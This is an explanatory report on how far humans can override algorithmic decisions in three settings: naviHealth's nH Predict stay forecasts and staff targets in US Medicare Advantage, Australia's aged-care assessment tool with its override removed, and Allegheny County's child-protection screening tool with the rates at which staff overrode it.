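naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay, employs nurses and therapists who follow patients for weeks and often speak to them, unlike Cigna's doctors, who took about a second to refuse a claim from a patient they had never met. In 2022 and 2023, naviHealth gave its nurses and therapists a target for how closely their patients' stays should match a computer forecast.

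In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health-news outlet, reported that naviHealth reviewers had a target tied to the algorithm's forecast. Four of their stories, based on internal documents and interviews with mostly anonymous staff, appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, has owned naviHealth since May 2020. UnitedHealth says the forecast only guides staff, and it is fighting a related lawsuit.

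The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member, so each extra day in a nursing facility costs the insurer money. In 2022 an average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of care at home cost about $1,907, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Nursing homes have the opposite incentive, and for decades some kept patients longer than necessary. Most patients would also rather be at home.

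### How nH Predict makes a forecast

The forecast comes from a program called nH Predict. A naviHealth employee enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. The program finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and uses their records to estimate how much therapy the patient will need, how many days the stay will last and when it should end. Staff run it in the hospital and again when the patient reaches the nursing facility. Within minutes, it forecast a 17-day stay for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

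Such a forecast is based on how long similar patients stayed, which may not be how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias, told STAT that some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and that the algorithm learns from those departures too. If an insurer stops paying on the forecast date and the shortened stays later enter the database, the forecast will look accurate even if the patients needed more time. When STAT investigated, naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performs.

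Several former employees nevertheless found the program helpful for understanding a patient's condition. They objected to what managers did with the date.

### Who may approve and who may refuse

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the human roles. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, works with the patient and the facility and can approve care but not deny it. If the coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

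The medical director is supposed to apply Medicare's criteria. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. The company calls nH Predict a support tool that helps patients and staff plan ahead, and says it does not decide coverage.

By UnitedHealth's account, the coordinator can approve more days than the forecast, and so can the doctor after a referral. But former coordinators told STAT that they had to ask for extensions and that the doctors refused most of their requests. UnitedHealth was describing its practice in 2026 and the staff were mostly describing 2021 to 2023, so the rules may have changed in between.

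In 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained internally that doctors had cut off coverage for seriously ill patients whom the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor explained that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that naviHealth was unaware of these complaints and trained its doctors to read every document in a case. Former staff also said managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining.

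naviHealth had a separate rule for some patients who had not yet been admitted. Until November 2023, frontline staff could not approve nursing-facility care for most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home, or for people whose dementia might limit the benefit of therapy. They had to send these requests to a doctor. The company said that the cases were complex and needed a physician's expertise, which is a good reason for a referral. But one current and one former employee said that the doctors almost always refused. naviHealth rejected that description, though it also said that it did not know its denial rates. Without those rates, it could hardly show that a referral gave these patients a real chance of approval.

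### The 3% and 1% targets

STAT obtained a document listing the 2023 performance goals of one case manager, a coordinator who follows patients through their stay. The employee had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast overall, compared with 3% in 2022.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If nH Predict forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days. One patient could stay much longer than forecast if others left early.

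A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% figure used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into the reasons when someone missed it. However, the figure appeared in one employee's goals, and a presentation to staff tracked monthly results. naviHealth fired Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, in 2023 for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She said her caseload had made her fall behind.

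The change from 3% to 1% may have tightened the target less than it appears, because the 2023 goal counted "short stays", in which a patient soon goes back to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If a patient with a 16-day forecast returns to hospital after three days, the 13 unused days can offset longer stays by the case manager's other patients. A 1% target that includes short stays could therefore be easier to meet than a 3% target that leaves them out.

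### A 16.6-day forecast and a denial on day 17

The Senate subcommittee describes a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019 with a forecast stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day.

The patient appears to be Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, whose case STAT also described. Medical notes from that June recorded that she was in extreme pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment.

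Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client. Her denial came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and before the targets STAT reported, so those targets cannot have caused it. But a doctor used the forecast to support her denial, which is evidence against the claim that the forecast plays no part in coverage decisions.

Her forecast of 16.6 days also shows how much it matters whether a target applies to each patient or to a group. One per cent of that forecast is about four hours, and 3% is about 12 hours. A 17-day stay exceeds the forecast by 2.4%, which would meet a per-patient target of 3% but miss one of 1%.

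Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, like one STAT observed, and each patient is forecast to stay 16.6 days. The forecasts total 448 days, so the 1% target allows about four and a half extra days for the whole group. She could give all of them to one patient, who would leave on about day 21. If one patient needed three weeks more than forecast, the other 26 would have to leave an average of 15 hours early to keep the group within the target.

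Even if the forecasts are right on average, one employee's caseload is too small for early and late departures to cancel out reliably, as they would in a very large group. The table assumes that the forecasts are right on average, that individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure), and that totals follow a bell curve. The last column gives the chance of exceeding the target by luck alone.

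| Patients counted | Total forecast | Extra days allowed at 1% | Chance of missing the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.6 days | 0.17 | 49% |
| 27 | 448 days | 4.5 | 46% |
| 500 | 8,300 days | 83 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 1.66 million days | 16,600 | almost none |

The 1% target could be a sensible check on the forecasts' accuracy across the whole company, but a case manager judged on 27 patients would miss it nearly half the time even if she approved no unnecessary days. She can't control which patients catch pneumonia, so she can only try to meet the target by asking for fewer extensions.

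### When patients appealed

When naviHealth cut off payment for a patient's care, the patient could appeal to an outside contractor working for Medicare. One former case manager told STAT that a supervisor had her request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could review the case again. She said another denial nearly always followed, so winning gave the patient three or four more days. naviHealth said it might issue a new denial because an obstacle to going home, such as the lack of a wheelchair ramp, had been removed, or because it disagreed with the contractor.

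Lynch said naviHealth also counted appeals for each case manager, and that her supervisor told her she had too many. Staff could therefore miss expectations by requesting more days for patients or by having patients who appealed for more days themselves. The company said it wanted to know the reasons for appeals so it could improve its service, and that it did not want to intimidate anyone.

### What happened to UnitedHealth's denial rates

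The Senate subcommittee obtained figures that insurers do not normally publish. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, denied 8.7% of requests for admission to post-acute facilities in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Post-acute care makes up a small part of all requests, so anyone who saw only the overall rate would have missed the change.

The subcommittee also collected rates from Humana and CVS, the other two large Medicare Advantage insurers:

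| Type of facility | UnitedHealthcare, 2019 and 2022 | Humana, 2019 and 2022 | CVS, 2019 and 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4%, 12.6% | 7.1%, 6.3% | 18.8%, 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6%, 71.4% | 55.4%, 51.3% | 39.3%, 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7%, 83.7% | 57.3%, 61.4% | 61.7%, 72.5% |

The figures are only weak evidence that nH Predict caused the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials. They count refusals to admit a patient, whereas the targets concerned how long admitted patients stayed. A UnitedHealth witness has also sworn that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for the second and third types of facility. Multiplying the rates by the number of requests gives about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, with about 40% of the increase coming from those two types. If the witness is right and the same was true in 2022,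 something other than the forecast caused that 40%.

CVS denied a larger share of nursing-facility requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for nursing facilities fell slightly. Using naviHealth therefore did not by itself make denials rise, and UnitedHealthcare's increase may owe more to how its managers ran the reviews.

There is some evidence about what those managers wanted. In March 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that would approve some requests automatically and send others to staff. Minutes from April record that tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. In May, members worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates"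 in the Medicare Advantage division. They tentatively approved the model, but agreed to consider later whether some cases should go to a person instead.

In these minutes, managers treat human review as an expense, but the minutes don't show software issuing denials, and the model was not nH Predict. The subcommittee's staff acknowledge that clinicians still made the decisions and that those using the model issued denials more often. If those clinicians had found evidence that others missed, the extra denials were an improvement.

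A January 2022 presentation described a coordinator running nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied the program decided admissions. But one current and one former employee told STAT that naviHealth had used the algorithm to screen requests for nursing-facility admission, and the current employee said this stopped in the summer of 2023.

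None of these rates shows how many denials were mistaken. The health department's inspector general examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019 and found that 13% of the prior-authorization requests met Medicare's rules, as the subcommittee notes. That sample covered many insurers and came before most of UnitedHealthcare's increase. A similar sample from 2022 could show whether the company had begun refusing more people who qualified.

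### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

On 14 November 2023, the day STAT reported the 1% target, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The judge allowed part of the case to proceed on 13 February 2025, a date given in Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. He held that federal Medicare law displaced several state-law claims, but he kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the court can consider whether it kept that promise.

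UnitedHealth wanted to begin with evidence about the named plaintiffs only, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in its *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, required the company to hand over records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. The company must also hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. It does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

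The personnel records probably matter more than the code because they could show whether a coordinator who exceeded the forecast lost pay or got a warning. They could also show whether medical directors had a similar target, which STAT did not report.

In the latest dispute, UnitedHealth asked on 10 August 2026 to add a "filed-rate" defence, which can bar customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs say that members overpaid because they did not receive the review by doctors that they had paid for, and they argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company raised the defence far too late. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In its March order, the court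 left open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

### What Medicare now requires

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage plans, effective 1 January 2024. Insurers must decide whether care is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances, and may not use an algorithm that ignores them. They may apply their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. They may refuse care in a particular type of post-acute facility only if the patient does not meet Medicare's criteria for care there.

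CMS explained in a memo of 6 February 2024 that, under the rule, software may help predict how long a patient will stay, but the decision must be based on the individual patient. CMS had earlier told STAT that a prediction "alone" could not justify ending payment and that a qualified clinician had to reassess the patient first.

That would forbid an automatic cut-off on day 17. Its effect is less clear when a doctor can see the forecast while examining the file, or when a coordinator decides not to ask for more days because of her target. The Senate subcommittee criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing the person who assesses the patient. The subcommittee recommended that insurers disclose how they use such software and that their internal committees write rules to protect reviewers from its influence.

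For 2024, CMS planned audits of insurers covering about 88% of Medicare Advantage members, with physicians checking some of the denials. Those physicians can find a wrong denial in a file but are less likely to notice that a coordinator never requested an extension, so auditors would also need to see the staff's performance goals.

CMS has since brought similar reviews to traditional Medicare, which had required prior authorization for very few services. Its trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Under the design CMS announced in 2025, software may support the review, but a licensed clinician must make any decision that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria. CMS pays the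 companies a share of the money their reviews save, adjusted for quality, so they too have a reason to set targets for their clinicians. Requiring a clinician's decision would not by itself prevent that. By UnitedHealth's account, naviHealth already met this requirement, since only its physicians could issue a denial.

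## Home care for older Australians: an override removed by law

Since 1 November 2025, the people who assess older Australians for home care have no longer been able to override the funding level that software calculates, even if they think it is wrong. The rule applies to Support at Home, a national programme that pays for nursing, cleaning, gardening and other help so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. UnitedHealth's doctors, by contrast, could at least on paper approve a longer stay than the algorithm forecast.

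### How the tool reaches a result

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a structured digital questionnaire. The assessor interviews the older person about their physical health, memory, mood and daily life, and enters the answers. The assessor can add any of 11 established clinical tests that seem relevant, such as a mobility index or a depression scale. One algorithm then uses the answers to determine whether the person qualifies for ongoing help at home and how much funding they get, and a second sets their priority in the queue.

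The funding calculation has three steps, according to documents that Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their current help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps. The Rules do not contain the regression equations for the third, which give each factor a statistical weight, as an official noted in an email of 19 October 2025.

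The result is one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. Someone with lighter needs may instead get basic help from a separate scheme, or no ongoing help.

An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to approve services, then makes the formal decision. The delegate has no more freedom over the level than the assessor. Under the department's instructions, staff must not, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4.

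| Question | Who settles it |
| --- | --- |
| Which clinical tests to use and what answers to record | Assessor |
| Whether the person qualifies for ongoing home support | Algorithm |
| Funding level, from 1 to 8 | Algorithm |
| Priority in the queue | Algorithm |
| Short-term restorative, end-of-life or transition care | Assessor may override the tool |
| Nursing-home care, permanent or temporary | Assessor may override the tool, if she isn't also recommending ongoing home support |
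| What goes into the support plan | Assessor and older person, within the funding level |

The software still has an override function for the exceptions in the table. If an assessor used it to change a home-support level, the software would display a prompt for her reason. The department planned to monitor these entries from 1 November and raise them with the assessor's employer as part of managing its contract, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted.

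### Decided before the tool was in regular use

Before November 2025, assessors used clinical judgment to choose one of four funding levels, as aged-care specialists Kathy Eagar and Paul Sadler explain in *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* (Pearls and Irritations). The department began testing the IAT in April 2023 with a three-month pilot that produced 22,002 assessments. It then asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were good enough to build a funding classification on.

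Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would work alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect funding directly. Its remit did not include assessing whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. It also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants took the depression test or either of two incontinence tests, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors did very few memory tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department told them how important these were.

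The department still cites the 22,000 assessments in defence of the algorithm, but Taylor Fry never said that they justified removing the human decision. The government made that choice in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, as senators heard at a hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The budget came out in May 2024, and the department planned to start using the classification that July, so the government apparently decided to end overrides before assessors had used the tool outside a trial.

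The guidance for assessors did not change until much later. A workforce guide from May 2025 still let them accept or adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new law took effect, the department issued a revised manual. In its talking points for phone calls to the assessors' employers, the department said the manual "clarified" when staff could override. But it also prepared an answer to a question that begins, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Officials therefore removed the override deliberately, although the department's wording played this down.

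The released documents do not show how often assessors overrode the tool while they could. The department could perhaps work this out from its records, since assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. A low rate would have suggested that keeping the override had little effect, while a high rate would have been a reason to find out whether the tool or the assessors were at fault. But the government made its decision before that year began, so it could not have considered that year's rate.

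### Consistency, cost and speed

The department's main argument is consistency. It wants people with similar characteristics and needs to get the same funding, and two assessors relying on their own judgment will sometimes give the same person different levels. The allegations against Earnest's loan underwriters show why that worry is reasonable. The department also says aged-care money is limited, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). When money is limited, a generous assessor in one town can lengthen the queue in another.

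However, a rule can be consistent and wrong. In statistics, the average squared error of a set of estimates has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + spread²

Bias is how far the results are too high or too low on average, and spread is how widely they scatter around that average. Suppose that everyone in a group needs A$40,000 of care a year. Assessors using their judgment get the average right, but their results scatter by A$8,000, so their typical error (the square root of bias squared plus spread squared) is A$8,000. The algorithm's results scatter by only A$3,000. If they are A$5,000 too low on average, the algorithm's typical error is about A$5,800, which is better than the assessors'. If they are A$10,000 too low on average, its typical error is about A$10,400, which is worse than the assessors', even though its results are still more consistent.

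These figures are invented, and good real ones do not seem to exist. The best way to build such a tool would be to check whether its assessments predict which services produce good results for people. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, according to Hindustan Times, and the designers relied instead on experts' estimates of how much support people would need. The article says the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, which would be a bias in the sense above. The article also argues that errors in the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them. They may, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and few people take every test.

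The case for discretion is that rules are always incomplete and every client is different. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that an assessment without discretion can respond only to what the tool allows, and reports that assessors feel "handcuffed". The ban doesn't make assessments fully consistent, because assessors still choose the tests and enter the answers. An assessor who expects the tool to give too low a result could record that a client is less steady on her feet than she is. This would have the same effect as an override but leave no record for the department to monitor. This is only a possibility, but any rule that stops staff from changing the result while letting them enter the inputs creates the temptation.

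The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, has also cited cost and speed. In a radio interview on 4 June 2026, he said that people in the old programme had about A$4 billion in unspent funds that could have gone to others in need. He later said that letting assessors decide again could cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by around five months.

Eagar and Sadler call the later figures unsubstantiated. They put the unspent money at A$4.2 billion among 293,000 people, or about A$14,000 each, and say there were good reasons for much of it. People saved for a bad spell after a hospital stay, or couldn't find a care worker. Some had more than they needed, but nobody knows how many. Eagar led the design of the classification that sets nursing-home funding, so she does not oppose formulas in general. Both have worked with care providers, which benefit from higher funding.

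As reported, the minister's cost estimate of A$6 billion to A$11 billion has no stated period. More than 390,000 people were on ongoing packages in June 2026, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. If the estimate is annual, it comes to A$15,000 to A$28,000 per person. To reach that, assessors would have to raise nearly everyone by a level or more, which is hard to believe. If it covers four years, the usual span of Australian budget estimates, it comes to about A$3,800 to A$7,000 per person a year. That is close to the smallest step between two levels and much more plausible.

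The claim about waiting is harder to follow, because changing a level takes an assessor very little time. The minister may have meant that higher levels would use up the budget. If overrides made the average package 10% more expensive, the money for 390,000 packages would pay for only about 355,000. But this holds only if money limits the number of packages. According to HeadTopics, an MP told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and Rae blamed providers' limited capacity. By his account, then, a shortage of money was not the main limit on packages that year.

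### Complaints, and the assessor's role

About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment when the Hindustan Times article appeared, and the Ombudsman was still investigating. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people challenge decisions, reported that requests for information and advocacy rose 50% over three months. In March 2026, the minister insisted that complaints were minimal, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*.

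The 800 requests probably amount to less than 1% of the assessments done in those months, if assessors worked at the same rate as in 2024–25. But the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of wrong results, for the same reasons as with Cigna's appeals. Applicants often don't know how the tool reached their score, so they can't tell whether it made a mistake.

An applicant has 28 days to ask the department for a formal review of the level. The department says the Rules do not allow any ongoing level other than the tool's result, so a reviewer can presumably correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not override that result.

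It is too early to say whether the new system has shortened waits. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, just before the change, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. HeadTopics reports that in June 2026 more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help they were already approved for. These are different queues, so the two totals can't show a trend.

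The department told assessors that they still played "a critical role" because they used their clinical judgment to complete the questionnaire. At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they couldn't override the tool. The department has also attributed wrong results to the assessors. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticised that position. (DoHDA is the department, and SAH is Support at Home.) The department has a point when an assessor has entered a wrong answer, which she can have corrected, but she has nothing to correct when every answer is right and the level is still too low.

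Other watchdogs agreed with the critics. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners called for human oversight and accessible review. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the IAT, long waits and rising prices among the factors that "all too often" speed up older people's decline.

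### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began investigating the matter in April 2026. Critics objected that he was examining the complaints and not the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In his report, published on 26 October, he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

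Anderson confirmed that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, even when they judge a result clinically inappropriate. The government had therefore removed the override deliberately. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his scathing remark that department officials "did not, and may still not, understand" important parts of the legal rules they had drawn up themselves.

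He also called the IAT a "technological black box" because public information did not explain how answers lead to results. The official who wrote the October 2025 email had said that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be fair, since even a simple formula is opaque to people who can't see it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

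EconoTimes reports a further finding that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One recommendation called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and published algorithms, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions. EconoTimes also reports a finding that the trials and consultations the department cited concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a UA.News summary of Guardian coverage, reports that the department held no meaningful consultation on the current model.

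The department had also failed to check that all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed. Unqualified assessors would damage the algorithm's results as well as any overrides, because the algorithm depends on the answers they enter. The missing checks therefore don't by themselves justify preventing overrides.

The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people got a wrong one, so Orange City Life's statement that many outcomes were inappropriate cannot be based on a measured error rate. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. SocialMag, a French-language news site, rightly notes that such a case is not a statistical evaluation. The Ombudsman's report is good evidence about how the department ran the system but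 much weaker evidence about the algorithm's accuracy.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important for overrides is to change the law so that assessment delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for a comprehensive review of the legislation and the algorithm's rules, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, and stronger audits.

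### A bill, and a review route planned for 2027

Parliament was already considering a similar change. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, had introduced a private member's bill to let assessors vary a result they considered inaccurate in their clinical judgment. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the bill had passed the Senate although the governing Labor party voted against it. Labor has a majority in the lower house, and the bill had not become law when Anderson reported.

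Under this pressure, Rae promised human oversight of contested results, with consultation over the Australian winter. UA.News dates the announcement of a review route to July 2026, but SocialMag dates it to 16 October. These are probably two stages of one plan, a promise around the start of July and a more definite scheme in October. The route should open in January 2027 and would let assessors, in exceptional circumstances, refer a result they think is wrong to the department.

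The plan leaves much unresolved under the five conditions in the first section. Assessors have met the applicant, so they are well placed to notice a bad result. But a person who gets level 3 and needs level 4 may never qualify for referral, because her situation is ordinary rather than exceptional. Anderson's test, whether the result is clinically inappropriate, would cover her.

The department's reviewer would not have met the applicant and would depend on the recorded answers and the assessor's explanation. That could work if the assessor can write freely about what the questionnaire misses and the department has enough reviewers. If assessors referred 2% of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would receive 4,000 cases. At two hours each, those would require about five full-time reviewers. If the department assigned only one, frail applicants would have to wait in another queue.

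Unless the government changes the Rules, neither the assessor who visits the applicant at home nor the reviewer in Canberra can legally depart from the formula. By contrast, child-protection staff in Allegheny County, discussed next, can override their tool themselves.

It is also unclear whether assessors could use the route without being penalised. Their employers hold five-year contracts with the department, worth A$1.5 billion in total, and the department has already used contract management to discourage overrides. If it treated frequent referrals as a sign of poor work, assessors would soon refer few cases. An assessor who refers a case also risks having the department look for errors in her own answers.

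The department has only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and points to the review route instead. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, said that the system "isn't always getting it right" and that the government would consider the report carefully. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due in the first half of 2027. HeadTopics reports that a Senate committee has since recommended changing the law immediately to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. If the government keeps to its timetable, the review route will open before the independent review reports.

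## Child-protection calls in Allegheny County: an override that staff use

Staff who handle child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can still reject the software's recommendation, a power that Australia's aged-care assessors lost. In the published figures, they rejected it in 18% to 39% of the cases that the software had marked for investigation. The county, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, introduced the software, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. Most of the research on how staff use the tool covers the years up to 2020, so it describes past practice.

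### From the phone call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate reports of possible neglect, such as truancy or a parent's drug use. It considers the tool's score only when making that choice.

A call screener questions the caller, may contact a school or doctor, and looks up the family in the county's data warehouse, which holds records of earlier child-protection cases, court appearances and jail stays. The screener then runs the tool, which uses those records to estimate the probability that a court will order each child's removal from the home within two years. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Investigators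 never see the score, so it can't influence what they conclude about the family.

At first, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in", which meant an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to close the call. Since November 2018 the county has called this the high-risk protocol, and the screen shows that label instead of a number. The county added a low-risk protocol at the same time. It covers scores of 12 or less where every child is at least seven, and the default is not to investigate (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Other families get a score without a recommendation, so staff have nothing to override.

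### How often supervisors overrode the tool

Three sources give figures for cases that the tool had marked for investigation. The earliest figure is in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). A footnote in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a rate for the two years from December 2016, which partly overlap with the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. The latest figure is in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), by two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince.

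| Period | Source | Share not investigated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2016 to December 2017 | De-Arteaga and colleagues | 34% |
| December 2016 to November 2018 | Allegheny County Department of Human Services | 39% |
| October 2019 to October 2020 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 18% |

An earlier study, which the county cites, put the rate at about a quarter. Staff also departed from the default for low-risk cases, investigating 19% of them in 2019–20.

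The drop to 18% might mean that staff had begun to defer to the tool, but other things changed too. The county replaced the model twice, and the pandemic disrupted the call centre for the second half of the period. From July 2019 the county also required a full investigation of most new calls about families with an open case, and the 18% includes those families. They made up 15% of all neglect cases. If they also made up 15% of high-scoring cases, and staff investigated all of those, the override rate for the remaining families was about 21%. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also grouped calls made within 14 days of each other into one case, and counted the case as investigated if any of the calls led to an investigation.

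### When the screen showed the wrong score

After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been giving the tool wrong inputs. Some live database queries returned zero when the family's records held a different value. The displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one on the screen. They left out calls that the law required staff to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls where staff had seen a score and had a choice. If staff had simply followed the screen, calls with the same displayed score would have led to investigations equally often, whatever the correct score was. They did not:

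| Score on the screen | Correct score | Share investigated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | Same or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | All such cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | Too low for a mandatory investigation | 57% |

Staff were better at resisting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Families who should have had a mandatory investigation got one about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only at the top of the scale, where staff overrode 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels. That figure overstates how well staff detected errors, because they overrode about a third of all "mandatory" labels.

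The investigators' findings suggest that staff had good reason to disregard the low scores. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families.

Staff may not have realised that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could see the family's records, including the child-protection history that the tool was misreading. If they relied mainly on those, their decisions would match the correct score better than the displayed one even if nobody noticed an error. The children would be equally well protected, but the result would be better evidence of staff reading the file than of their skill at checking software.

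It is therefore unclear how much, if at all, the score influenced them. The investigation rate for families with a correct score in the mandatory range rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool because they saw no change in policy at the time. However, the county's 2019 summary says the launch was accompanied by new rules on when to send someone to the home before deciding and a larger role for screeners in recommending decisions, either of which could have contributed to the rise.

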